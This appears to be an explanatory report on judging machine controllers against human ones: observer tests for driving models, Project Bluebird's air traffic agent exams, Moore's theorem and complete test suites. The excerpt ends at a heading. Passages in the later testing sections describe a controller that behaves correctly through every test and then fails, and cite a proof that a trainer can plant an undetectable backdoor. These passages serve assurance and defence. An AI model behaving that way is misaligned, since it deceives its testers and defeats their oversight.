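However, interactive tests can introduce clues unrelated to the model's driving. In Munich, the researchers made the merging car enter the slip road unusually fast so that it would meet the participant at the right moment. Data also took time to travel between the model and the simulator, and the model received no indicator signals. These problems may account for some of the participants' success. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such problems made certain results difficult to interpret.

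### What a failure to distinguish supports

If judges can't tell the controller from the operator, that is evidence that they could find no useful difference in the runs they saw. The evidence is stronger if the same judges could recognise a different machine. Acerbo's participants spotted the conventional controller, so inattention or a poor simulator can't easily explain their difficulty with DriViDOC. The rule-based model provides the same check in the cutting-in study. Stanton and colleagues included no such comparison, so their survey can't show whether Autopilot drove exactly like a person or the clips were too short to reveal a difference.

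A tank engineer could include 20 recordings of the faulty controller that leaves the valve still until an alarm sounds. If the judges couldn't tell those from recordings of the human operator either, their failure to recognise the replacement controller would be very little evidence that it behaves like the operator.

Judges may also overlook information that is in the recordings. *Are you a robot?* (Maresca, Grazioli and colleagues, 2024) presents a program for detecting autonomous vehicles from their behaviour, using camera images and data on the vehicles' state. Such a program can compare thousands of small speed changes that no spectator could remember. So even if human judges can't tell the machine from the human, the outputs of the two may still have different distributions.

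Judges can perceive a difference between machine and human and still attach the wrong labels. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a version of the imitation game in which GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to adopt a persona, passed as human 73% of the time. If the judges had been unable to tell it from the real people, this figure would have been close to 50%. They apparently noticed something about its replies and took it as a sign that it was human. A controller that seems more human than the operator has therefore fooled the judges without matching the operator.

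Success in an observer test is even weaker evidence of safety. Cascetta and colleagues suggest that regulators could allow autonomous cars on the road as long as people can't distinguish them from human-driven ones in recurrent driving conditions. They add that safety must be guaranteed, but the observer test would contribute little to that guarantee, because most dangerous situations are not recurrent and a car that imitated a careless driver well would pass.

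### Recognisable machines

The same rule could keep a safer car off the road because it leaves unusually long gaps. Li and colleagues found that passengers could partly tell the AI from the human drivers, but their ratings of safety and comfort did not differ between the two. Keeping precisely to the centre of the lane can make a car easy to recognise as automated, but *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, by Peng, Merat and colleagues, cites research in which people considered such a car more competent than one that drifted.

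In Peng and colleagues' own study, by contrast, 24 people in a moving simulator rated two replayed human drives as more comfortable and natural than a drive by a machine-learning controller, even though the controller had learned from human driving. Participants judged naturalness by how close the drive was to their own driving, so their ratings reflected taste as much as quality. Those who enjoyed thrills found the more aggressive human drive more natural. In Munich, participants also rated the i4Driving model as less safe than the human driver when it merged or changed lanes.

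A controller that judges can tell from a human may therefore be better, worse or just different, and the judges' reasons are more useful than their score. If operators recognise the tank controller by its hundreds of tiny valve movements, the engineers can leave it as it is unless the movements wear out the valve. If operators recognise it because it keeps filling the tank for a minute after the outflow has stopped, the engineers have found a fault.

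## Air traffic control agents examined as trainee controllers

In Project Bluebird, instructors who train air traffic controllers have watched software work and recorded its mistakes, as they do with people. The project is a partnership between NATS (the UK's main provider of air traffic control), the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute (a research institute for data science and AI). The researchers call their programs agents, because "controller" in this field means a person. An agent manages the simulated traffic in one sector, or block of airspace, by issuing clearances, which are instructions to an aircraft to change its height, heading or speed.

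*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the examination, which is called Machine Basic Training. Instructors grade the machine's work by the standards for human trainees. They don't have to guess whether a machine is in control, as judges do in an observer test.

### The course and the exam

New trainees at NATS take a five-month course called Area Basic. Besides classroom lessons, each trainee works through about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway. The trainee watches a radar screen, gives clearances by voice to a person who plays the pilots, and records the clearances on paper strips. Instructors grade six areas of competence, but the agents' version of the exam covers only some of them.

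| Area | What a trainee has to do | In the agents' exam |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keep aircraft apart and make sure they will stay apart | Yes |
| Controlling | Instruct aircraft effectively, allowing for how they climb and turn | Yes |
| Planning | Foresee conflicts and prepare for them | Yes |
| Coordination | Agree with neighbouring sectors where and at what height aircraft will cross, and keep to it | Partly |
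| Communication | Use the correct radio phrases and manage the frequency | No |
| Human factors | Show a good attitude to training and recover from mistakes | No |

The researchers adapted the course over a year, drawing on 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors. Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but the final exercises stay hidden from them, as they do from trainees. In the exam, an agent controls traffic in three final exercises for thirty minutes each. An instructor, who knows which parts of the job are out of scope, watches each run and writes a report. The instructor grades each area as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved.

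A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and decides whether each area is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error seldom leads to failure, but a repeated error or a flaw in technique may. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

This is a closed-loop trial because the agent's clearances move the simulated aircraft. The human reference is a written standard that experts interpret, not a set of recordings. The researchers had logs of 12 to 18 trainee runs of each final exercise, but they used these to check the simulator and did not publish a comparison of the trainees' grades with the agents'. The results therefore show how well an agent met the standard for trainees, but not whether it did as well as a typical trainee.

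### Work the agents did not have to do

Leaving out communication also makes the other areas easier. An agent sends its clearances as text in a fixed format and can send several at once, while a trainee must speak them one at a time, listen to each pilot repeat the instruction and correct any mistake. If each exchange takes 10 seconds, a person can give at most six clearances a minute. An agent loses no time in the exam by giving many unnecessary clearances, but on a real frequency they might delay an urgent one.

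The simulator also kept the flight strips up to date for the agents. It fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, and agents did not have to negotiate with neighbouring controllers to resolve a conflict. Developers could switch off the wind if an agent couldn't cope with it. The researchers left such things out to avoid engineering work that had little to do with keeping aircraft apart. That is reasonable for a research prototype, but a satisfactory grade for Planning or Coordination is weaker evidence of skill for an agent than for a trainee.

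An agent that fully passed Area Basic would still not be equivalent to a working controller, because the course is the first stage of training. Trainees who pass it go on to more advanced courses before they control real traffic.

Qualified controllers also adapt to their colleagues in ways that a solo exam would not reveal. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed controllers in two UK operations rooms. With a colleague they knew well, controllers relied more on unspoken agreements and shortcuts, which could save time and fuel. With someone newly qualified, they worked more formally and made their intentions explicit. They also tracked how busy their colleagues were and adjusted their own work to suit. An agent might handle its own sector perfectly and still make work harder for controllers in neighbouring sectors if it doesn't adapt in these ways.

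Nobody has yet decided how such agents would be used. Procter and Rouncefield describe two possibilities: the agent controls a sector while a person supervises, or a person controls it while the agent makes recommendations. NATS's *Project Bluebird* page also mentions agents that could advise controllers. The exam tests neither arrangement, because the agent works alone and nobody has to notice a bad clearance in time to stop it.

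### Agreement between the graders

Grades are only useful if different instructors would give similar ones. To check this, the researchers replayed 19 runs of about half an hour each, some by human trainees and some by agents, in the same simulator. At least seven instructors graded each run independently.

Spearman's rho measures how similarly two instructors rank the runs, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order, with 0 meaning no relationship. The mean was 0.59. Kendall's W measures agreement in a whole group, from 0 to 1, and was 0.64. Agreement was clearly lower when the researchers repeatedly shuffled the scores at random, so chance does not explain the result.

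The second figure adds little to the first. If *m* instructors rank all the runs without ties,

*W* = (1 + (*m* − 1) × mean rho) / *m*

With seven instructors and a mean rho of 0.59, this gives 0.65. Consistent harshness by an instructor also doesn't affect either figure, since it doesn't change the order of the runs. The researchers calculated intraclass correlations as well, including a version that accounts for harshness, and report similar results.

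Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong because individual grades were usually close to the most common one. With only four grades, that standard is not very demanding, and a mean rho of 0.59 is better called moderate. If each instructor's ranking is a noisy measurement of the same underlying quality, about 59% of its variation comes from differences between the runs and the rest from the instructor. Averaging seven instructors would raise that share to about 91%, but in the exam only one instructor watches each run. The final assessor reads three detailed reports, which should reduce the effect of one odd opinion.

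Instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees. This matters because unfamiliar behaviour could have been impossible to grade. The researchers reported no appreciable difference in consistency, but, as with the alarm times, this does not show that the two were equivalent. Instructors can also agree with each other and all be wrong. If an agent turns an aircraft early, seven instructors might assume that it has predicted a conflict, when it would have made the same turn with no other aircraft around.

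### How closely the simulator matched the college

Each exercise contains conflicts that training specialists designed by hand. If the researchers' simulator flew an aircraft slightly too fast, it might remove one of those conflicts or create a new one. The researchers therefore took logs from the college's simulator, gave the same clearances at the same times in their own, and measured how far each aircraft was from its logged position.

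| Final exercise | Trainee runs | Aircraft within the limits | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The limits were 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the required separation of 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Instructors suggested them because errors within these limits were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. The researchers checked the aircraft outside the limits by hand to confirm that none had significantly changed an exercise. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) report in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* that the average errors in all 31 practice exercises were also well within the limits.

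The limits are generous for a pair of aircraft. If one is 2.5 miles too far east and the other 2.5 miles too far west, the distance between them could be wrong by 5 miles, the entire minimum horizontal separation. The average errors are much smaller, so this probably didn't happen often. However, the comparison shows only that one simulator resembles another. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence they would need about the simulator as a whole, and state that they don't yet claim to have assured it for its intended use.

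### Results for Falcon and Hawk

The researchers examined two prototypes in January 2025. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to cruising height sooner. Falcon represents each aircraft's route as a series of points and heights and repeatedly adjusts them in search of a safe and efficient plan. Hawk took the exam again in August, after changes to its rules.

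| Agent and exam | Areas graded satisfactory | Areas graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, Controlling, Planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, Planning, Coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well in Coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit heights. Hawk had no such guarantee, and in January three of its aircraft missed their exit heights, one by so much that it affected two sectors above. In August all of Hawk's aircraft reached their exit heights.

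In Controlling, Hawk received higher marks than Falcon on the individual runs in January, although the assessor found both unsatisfactory overall. Hawk's rules came partly from experts, so its techniques looked familiar to instructors, while Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. The exam therefore partly rewards resemblance to human technique. This is reasonable because other controllers have to anticipate what an agent will do, but it means a safe and efficient solution that nobody teaches could lose marks.

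For Planning, the January assessor found that Hawk seemed to recognise conflicts but made only short-term plans to deal with them. The developers changed Hawk's rules to find conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance, and in August the assessor noted that it did so. Written reasons were more useful than grades would have been, because "unsatisfactory" alone doesn't show a developer what to change.

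Some of Hawk's improvement may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three final exercises, so the August exam probably repeated the situations that the January comments described. Human trainees who resit an exam after detailed feedback have a similar advantage. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show how much of its improvement carries over to other situations.

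In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for CANSO, the trade body of air traffic control providers, Richard Cannon of NATS discussed why the agents had failed the first exam. The team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with real time, and it then sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon did not say which agent this was, but he blamed a lack of processing power rather than the agent's method. An instructor watching the radar could not have told which was at fault, because a good method that stops early may produce the same poor clearances as a bad one. The team also used analytical results to reach its conclusion.

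Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk's August result as close to a passing grade. It was close in the number of areas passed, but the remaining area was Safety, which they call the core of the job. They also write that current agents are nearing the performance of human controllers in routine situations, citing these exams as evidence. The exams are weak evidence for that claim because they are for first-stage trainees and neither agent passed.

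### Separation kept and separation ensured

No aircraft came too close to another in any of Falcon's or Hawk's exercises. However, the assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured the aircraft's safety. The assessor also found that Hawk had issued one unsafe clearance, adding headings only afterwards, and had failed to ensure separation six times.

Trainees learn to give clearances that will keep aircraft apart without further instructions. Predicting that two aircraft will miss each other is not enough, because the wind may change, a pilot may respond late or an aircraft may climb slowly.

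Suppose aircraft A is flying level at 34,000 feet. Aircraft B, on a crossing track at 30,000 feet, needs to climb to 38,000. In four minutes they will be less than 5 nautical miles apart, so by then their heights must differ by at least 1,000 feet. One controller clears B straight to 38,000 feet, expecting it to climb at 1,500 feet a minute and pass over A. Another clears B to 33,000 feet, waits until the aircraft have passed each other, and then clears B to 38,000.

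| What aircraft B does | Height difference after four minutes, cleared to 38,000 feet | Height difference after four minutes, cleared to 33,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs at 1,500 feet a minute | 2,000 feet | 1,000 feet |
| Does the same, but starts a minute late | 500 feet | 1,000 feet |
| Climbs at 1,000 feet a minute | 0 feet | 1,000 feet |

If B climbs as expected, the radar shows a good outcome both times. A score based on the distance between aircraft would rank the first controller higher, because B passes A with twice as much room. But the first clearance works only if B averages at least 1,250 feet a minute, while the second works at any rate of climb, even if the radio fails after B receives it. The second clearance still depends on the pilot stopping at 33,000 feet, and B may burn more fuel by levelling off.

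Uncertainty of this size is realistic. Pepper and colleagues tested their simulator's predictions against a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the predicted rate of descent was off by an average of 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for a standard industry model. Over two minutes, an error of 566 feet a minute would put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its expected height.

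Counting losses of separation would take much longer to expose the problem. If each of Hawk's six failures had a 1 in 20 chance of bringing two aircraft too close together, there would still be a 74% chance that none of them did. The instructor can mark the error every time it occurs, even if the aircraft stay far enough apart. Chance may also have mattered less in the exam than it would in real traffic, because the exam aircraft imitated those in the college simulator, and the researchers leave exercises with uncertain aircraft performance to future work.

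There is little reason to relax the trainee standard for software that has never controlled live traffic. A busy controller may not look at B again for two minutes, while an agent could check it at every radar update and stop the climb at 33,000 feet if it was too slow. This might make some direct climbs acceptable, provided the agent keeps working, the instruction gets through and the pilot responds in time. The trainee standard protects against a failure in any of the three.

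### What an expert can see of the method

An instructor can use the agent's clearances and the aircraft's positions to judge whether the agent has ensured separation, without examining its code. Together, they show what would happen if the agent did nothing more. The instructor needs a record of the clearances as well as the radar picture, because two aircraft passing safely look much the same on radar whether or not the agent protected them.

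Planning is harder to judge in this way. According to *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance. Controllers can only infer from its past clearances whether it behaves as if it had a plan. In August, the assessor wrote of Hawk that "forward planning was taking place". The assessor was right that Hawk moved aircraft early enough to resolve conflicts. However, a trainee who does this usually knows what the next two or three clearances will be, while Hawk depends on its rules producing a suitable next step each time.

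Procter and colleagues gave controllers more information than the exam's instructors would get from clearances alone. The display marked which other aircraft each agent treated as relevant to the one it was directing, and for Falcon it also showed the planned routes. The controllers thought aloud as they watched. In one case they saw Hawk treat an aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind it was catching up at 12 knots. At that speed, closing a gap of 5 nautical miles takes 25 minutes, and the controllers considered the risk negligible. Without the marking, they might have seen that Hawk was being cautious but not which aircraft had caused it.

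Hawk could therefore be too cautious about a conflict that barely existed and, in the exams, fail to guard adequately against others.

Even with the extra information, the controllers couldn't work out why Hawk kept directing one aircraft by headings when that aircraft could have returned to its own route. They liked seeing Falcon's complete plans but found them a lot to interpret. These preliminary findings come from what the controllers said and don't measure how often they understood an agent correctly.

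### The live shadow trial

Project Bluebird planned to test an agent on live traffic in 2026. Karp and Iannotta described the plan in *Aerospace America* before Easter 2025. The agent would receive real-time information about aircraft and send its instructions to copies of them in the simulator, while controllers at NATS's centre in Swanwick handled the real ones. Data would flow only out of the operations room, so the agent could not affect real aircraft. The researchers would then compare the agent's performance with the controllers'.

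Although the traffic would be live, the agent's clearances would change how the simulated aircraft moved, and the agent would then respond to those changes, so its clearances would be hard to compare one by one with the controllers'. Pepper and colleagues explain that aircraft outside the simulated sector repeat the movements of real traffic. These aircraft would not react if the agent sent an aircraft across the boundary at an unexpected place, although controllers in a neighbouring sector would.

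Earlier trials used recorded traffic. An agent controlled a sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers directed the traffic above it. The controllers then commented on the agent's work and pointed out problems with the simulator, such as a sector with the wrong shape or an aircraft arriving from an unlikely place. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but Karp and Iannotta give no figures.

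By early October 2026, no one had published a report that the live trial had taken place. In January, Keane and colleagues still described the trial as an aim and wrote that the ability to handle live data was under development, but Pepper and colleagues, writing for the same conference, described a live feed as already available. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), a March post about two awards for the project, doesn't mention the trial. NATS (2026) announced that it had used the simulator technology in autumn 2025 to assess people applying for controller training.

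## Why a finite test leaves untested behaviour open

An air traffic agent that did well in three half-hour exercises might still fail a fourth. More exercises would help, but in 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite amount of testing can show by itself how a machine will behave in every situation. His proof concerns finite-state machines, a simple model that fits many digital controllers.

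### The tank controller as a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine has a limited number of internal states. At each step it receives one input, which together with the current state determines its output and next state. Engineers call this kind of machine a Mealy machine.

Suppose the tank controller confirms a low reading before it acts. Once a minute it receives a reading, either N (normal) or L (low). After one L it does nothing visible, but after a second L in a row it opens the valve further. Two states, Calm and Alert, are enough to describe this behaviour.

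| Current state | Reading | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | N | Hold | Calm |
| Calm | L | Hold | Alert |
| Alert | N | Hold | Calm |
| Alert | L | Open | Alert |

The plant can treat this table as the specification, a written version of what a competent operator would do. The replacement controller is a black box that should match it. The two are behaviourally equivalent only if they agree on every possible sequence of readings, and there are infinitely many such sequences.

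### Moore's theorem

Moore showed that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some different machine would have given the same outputs in that experiment.

Suppose engineers send the controller 10,000 low-level alarms and it responds to all of them as the operator would. A copy of this controller with a counter added could respond to those 10,000 alarms in the same way and ignore the next one. The test would produce the same record for both controllers. Extending the test to 10,001 alarms would catch this copy but miss one that ignores only alarm 10,002. Although a long enough test would catch any given controller of this kind, no finite test would catch them all.

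Running many tests and restarting the controller before each one doesn't help, because the counter only has to count past the length of the longest test. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use the same argument to explain why no finite set of tests is complete. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) notes that for any finite set of tests, someone could construct a different machine that passes them all.

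The rule of three doesn't help either, because it requires independent trials, and the counter makes each response depend on how many alarms came before.

Moore's theorem doesn't make such a controller likely. It means that anyone who rules it out needs some information besides the recorded outputs.

### A limit on the number of states

Knowing how much the controller can remember helps rule out some untested behaviour. To answer 10,000 alarms and ignore the next, a machine needs at least 10,001 states, one for each number of alarms it may have answered so far. A controller with only two states therefore can't behave this way.

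Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently showed how to turn a limit on the number of states into a complete set of tests. Their procedure is called the W-method. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe its ingredients, which for the tank work out as follows:

1. Find input sequences that reach every state in the specification. Sending nothing leaves the machine in Calm, and sending L takes it to Alert.
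2. Find input sequences that tell the states apart by their outputs. A single L is enough, because the machine holds the valve in Calm and opens it in Alert.
3. Decide how many more states the controller might have than the specification. Call this number *k*.
4. Build the tests by joining a sequence from step 1, any sequence of up to *k* + 1 readings, and a sequence from step 2. Restart the controller before each test and compare its outputs with the specification.

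If there are no extra states, three tests remain after the engineers drop those that longer tests cover: NL, LNL and LLL. The correct outputs for LLL are hold, open, open. For the other two tests, the correct output is hold at every step.

These three tests are enough for any controller with at most two states. The first two outputs of LLL differ, so the controller must have been in a different state for each of those readings. It has no other states, so every reading must lead to one of these two, and the last L in each test shows which. Eight readings in total therefore establish what the controller will do over every possible shift, however long, which even 10,000 alarms could not do without the limit on states.

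*Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) states another condition of the method, that engineers can reliably return the machine to its starting state before each test. A controller that kept its alarm count in memory during a restart would break this condition. Lee and Yannakakis's 1996 survey, *Principles and Methods of Testing Finite State Machines*, also assumes that the machine doesn't change during the experiment, which rules out a software update halfway through.

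### The cost of extra states

The three tests become six if the controller might have one extra state, and 3,072 if it might have ten. The number grows much faster with more kinds of input. If the controller can receive five readings (lower alarm, low, normal, high and upper alarm) and might have ten extra states, engineers must try about 5¹⁰, or 9.8 million, input sequences after each transition.

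If the specification still has two states and one reading still tells them apart, this comes to about 88 million tests containing 1.1 billion readings. At one reading a minute, they would take about 2,100 years. Engineers who could run the controller's software separately at a million readings a second would finish in 18 minutes, but with 20 extra states even they would need more than 600 years. In general, according to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests grows at most in proportion to

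(states in the specification)² × (number of inputs)^(extra states + 1)

Choosing better tests can reduce the total but can't remove the exponential growth. Moore gave the example of a machine that works like a combination lock. Similarly, a controller could behave correctly until it received one particular sequence of ten readings after a restart, then make a mistake on the next reading. It would need only ten extra states to track its progress through the sequence. Any of the 9.8 million sequences could be the one that leads to the mistake, so a set of tests that omits a sequence will miss the controller that fails after it.

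Ten extra states is also very few for real software. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each yes-or-no variable added to a program can double the number of states. Fourteen such variables can represent 16,384 different values, enough to count 10,000 alarms. Vaandrager and Melse add that somebody testing a black box usually has no sensible way to set a small limit on the number of extra states. An engineer who has read the design, and so is not testing a black box, may have one.

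### Limiting distance instead of number

Vaandrager and Melse instead assume that every state of the controller, including any introduced by mistake, is within a few inputs of a situation the specification covers. They prove that the W-method finds every fault under this assumption, even when the controller has many more states than the method originally allowed for.

One of their examples is a model of the software that handles internet connections in the FreeBSD operating system. The model has 55 states and 13 kinds of input. A W-method test set designed for two extra states was originally guaranteed to cover machines with up to 57 states. It also covers machines with up to 9,309 states, provided that each state is within two inputs of one that the initial sequences reach. By the same formula, the tank's 88 million tests cover controllers with up to about 22 million states, if every state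 is within ten readings of Calm or Alert. The controller that counts 10,000 alarms is still outside this guarantee, because its last state is thousands of readings from either.

Some methods use fewer tests than the W-method, but they can lose this wider coverage. One of them produces five tests for a turnstile that unlocks when somebody inserts a coin. The tests detect every faulty turnstile with up to three states, but Vaandrager and Melse constructed a faulty one with five states that passes all five. It goes wrong when somebody inserts a coin, pushes, inserts another coin and pushes again, although all its states are within one input of the two states in the specification.

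Other researchers have extended complete testing to different kinds of machine. The tank's level is a number, not one of five labels, so engineers can't test every possible reading. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* shows that, for a class of machines with such inputs, testing a finite selection of values can support a conclusion about all of them. That conclusion still depends on an assumption about the controller that rules out a mistake occurring only at, say, 87.3 cm. Kocsis and colleagues adapted the W-method to non-deterministic machines, which can move to different states after the same input. Their version may suit specifications based on people, since an operator might open the valve on the second low reading or the third.

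### Black-box checking

A plant may care less about matching the operator in every detail than about meeting one requirement, for instance that two low readings in a row always open the valve. Black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis introduced in 1999, searches for violations of such a requirement. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2021), in *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*, describe how it works:

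1. A learning program sends input sequences to the controller and builds a finite-state model from the outputs.
2. A model checker, which can examine every possible path through a finite model, searches the model for a violation.
3. If it finds one, the program sends the same inputs to the real controller. Either the controller also violates the requirement, or the model is wrong and the program corrects it.
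4. If the model contains no violation, the program runs further tests to look for differences between the model and the controller. It uses any difference to improve the model and goes back to step 2. If it finds none, it reports that the controller meets the requirement.

A violation confirmed in step 3 is certain, because the real controller has produced it. A clean report depends on the tests in step 4. If the controller is the one that counts alarms, the program will quickly learn the two-state model, and the model checker will correctly find no violation in that model. The program will then miss the fault unless one of the step 4 tests contains at least 10,001 alarms.

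The original procedure avoids this problem by assuming a maximum number of states. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes the program as accepting the controller only after W-method tests have covered every size up to that maximum. This restores the guarantee but again requires an exponential amount of testing. In practice, programs often replace these tests with random inputs or a search guided by earlier results, in which case the final report is no longer a proof.

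Black-box checking is still a good way to find faults. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) treats this as its main purpose and calls a limit on the number of states a typically unrealistic assumption. It cites an earlier study of an elevator system, where the method found bugs in 0.003% to 7% of the time needed to learn the whole model, though this was a single test case. Shijubo and colleagues made the search up to 66% faster on a simulated automatic gearbox by also checking the model against a stricter requirement than the real one. The model violates the stricter requirement more often, which provides more promising inputs to try on the real system.

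These versions assume that the controller always responds the same way to the same history. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) extends the method to systems with random behaviour, such as devices on an unreliable wireless network. The program estimates the probability of a given kind of behaviour, such as a communication error, under the inputs most likely to cause it. Its last check compares the model with the real system on randomly chosen inputs. In experiments, the estimates were usually close to the true values, but random sampling can miss a rare sequence.

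### Smooth behaviour between tested points

An engineer might reply that nobody would build a controller to ignore alarm 10,001, because real controllers aren't designed to deceive their testers. A controller that responds correctly at 90 cm and 91 cm will probably also respond correctly at 90.5 cm.

Inferring untested behaviour from test results is reasonable when the design supports it. Suppose the engineers know that the controller's output depends only on the current level and changes by at most 2.5 points of valve opening per centimetre, and that the written reference for the operator changes no faster. If the two agree in 41 tests, one at each whole centimetre from 80 to 120, they can't differ by more than 2.5 points anywhere in between, because no level in that range is more than half a centimetre from a tested one.

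But those tests can't establish the limit of 2.5 points per centimetre, because the output could still jump between two tested levels. The limit has to come from the controller's design. Smoothness also helps much less when the controller has a memory. If its output depended on the last ten readings, testing every combination of the same 41 levels would take about 13 quadrillion tests.

Ordinary software can also change its behaviour abruptly without anyone intending it. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its AC electrical power if its generator control units ran for 248 days without a restart, because a counter in their software would overflow. Units with this fault closely resemble the controller in the proof of Moore's theorem. No test shorter than 248 days would have exposed the fault unless the testers set the counter forward.

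Engineers have less reason to assume that a learned controller responds smoothly. A typical neural network's output is continuous but can change very steeply. If the valve position could change by 1,000 points per centimetre, the controller and the operator could agree at every whole centimetre and still differ in between by as much as the valve's full range of 100 points. Researchers have often found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can alter how a network classifies it.

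The trainer may also act in bad faith. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can insert a backdoor that no practical amount of testing through its inputs and outputs will detect. A plant that buys a trained controller therefore has to consider who trained it as well as how it performed in tests.

### Proof from the program

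Formal verification replaces testing with a mathematical proof about the program. For the two-state controller, engineers can prove from the table that two low readings in a row always open the valve. Whichever state the controller is in, an L takes it to Alert, and in Alert another L opens the valve. The proof therefore covers every history, including those with more than 10,000 alarms. The same proof would fail for the counting controller, because its program does something else when the counter reaches 10,000.

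Shijubo and colleagues note that formal verification is impractical for large systems that combine software with physical equipment, and that it doesn't work on a black box. A proof also covers only the written requirement and assumes that the hardware runs the program correctly. Engineers may know every number in a large neural network and still be unable to complete a useful proof.

Engineers can sometimes verify a small program around the network rather than the network itself. For the tank, this guard could read the level every second, open the valve fully below 85 cm, close it above 115 cm, and otherwise leave it to the learned controller. This argument assumes that the outflow never exceeds 100 litres a minute and the valve moves immediately. Below 85 cm, at least as much liquid enters as leaves, so the level can't keep falling. Even with the valve shut, the level could drop by at most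 0.17 cm between two readings, so it would never reach the lower alarm at 80 cm. Above 115 cm nothing enters, and a similar calculation rules out the upper alarm.

This proof holds for a learned controller with any number of states, even one that contains a backdoor, as long as the controller can't interfere with the guard. Engineers still have to check the sensor, the valve and the maximum outflow at the plant.

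## How identical outputs can come from different internal workings

A guard can keep the tank within its alarm limits even if nobody knows how the learned controller works, but it can't show that the controller works properly. Two controllers may hold the valve in the same position while storing very different numbers, and the difference may affect the valve only when conditions change.

### A command the valve can't follow

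Suppose engineers disconnect the tank controller and feed it artificial readings on a test bench. This version uses integral action only, so it adds up deviations over time. It raises its valve command by 2 percentage points for every second that the level is 1 cm too low, and lowers it by the same amount for every second that the level is 1 cm too high. The command starts at zero.

For 30 seconds, the engineers send a reading of 90 cm, which is 10 cm low. An operator who sees the same reading opens the valve fully. The controller's command rises by 20 points a second, so after 5 seconds its valve is fully open too. But the command keeps rising, and after 30 seconds it has reached 2 × 10 × 30 = 600%. Then the engineers switch the reading to 110 cm.

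| Time | Reading | Operator's valve | Controller's valve | Controller's internal command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 90 cm | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| 30 s | 90 cm | 100% | 100% | 600% |
| 40 s | 110 cm | 0% | 100% | 400% |
| 55 s | 110 cm | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 s | 110 cm | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The operator closes the valve at once. The controller leaves it fully open for another 25 seconds because its command has to fall from 600% to 100% before the valve can move, an effect called integrator wind-up.

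A real tank can't jump from 90 to 110 cm, but wind-up can still cause trouble. Suppose the outflow rises to 100 litres a minute, so that even a fully open valve only holds the level at 90 cm. After five minutes the command is about 6,000%. The outflow then drops to 50 litres a minute, and the level climbs by 5 cm a minute. The command rises as the level climbs from 90 to 100 cm, then falls by the same amount as the level climbs from 100 to 110 cm. Two minutes after that, the level reaches the upper alarm at 120 cm with the valve still fully open and the command still at about 2,400%.

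With integral action alone, the level in this tank would keep swinging up and down. Most industrial controllers combine it with responses to the current deviation and to how fast the deviation is changing, which is called PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. Any of these controllers that includes integral action can wind up. *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026) lists overshoot and slow recovery among the effects.

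The usual fix is a small addition to the program. Calerga's *PID Windup* describes a method in which the controller subtracts its command from the position the valve can take and feeds the difference back into the sum, which stops the sum from growing without limit. While the valve is within its range, the difference is zero and the addition has no effect. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, likewise explains that such protection leaves a controller's normal behaviour unchanged.

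A controller with the protection and one without it could therefore agree exactly through months of trials in which the valve never reached a limit. If the protection simply capped the command at 100%, the two would agree even while the valve was fully open, and differ only when it was time to close it. Engineers can test for this without reading the program by holding the reading low for several minutes and then reversing it, but they have to think of the test first. Someone who has read the program and found an unprotected integral will know to try it. Engineers could also ask the supplier to record the internal command beside the valve position, so that the log would show the command at 600% before anything went wrong.

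### The part that inputs and outputs can reveal

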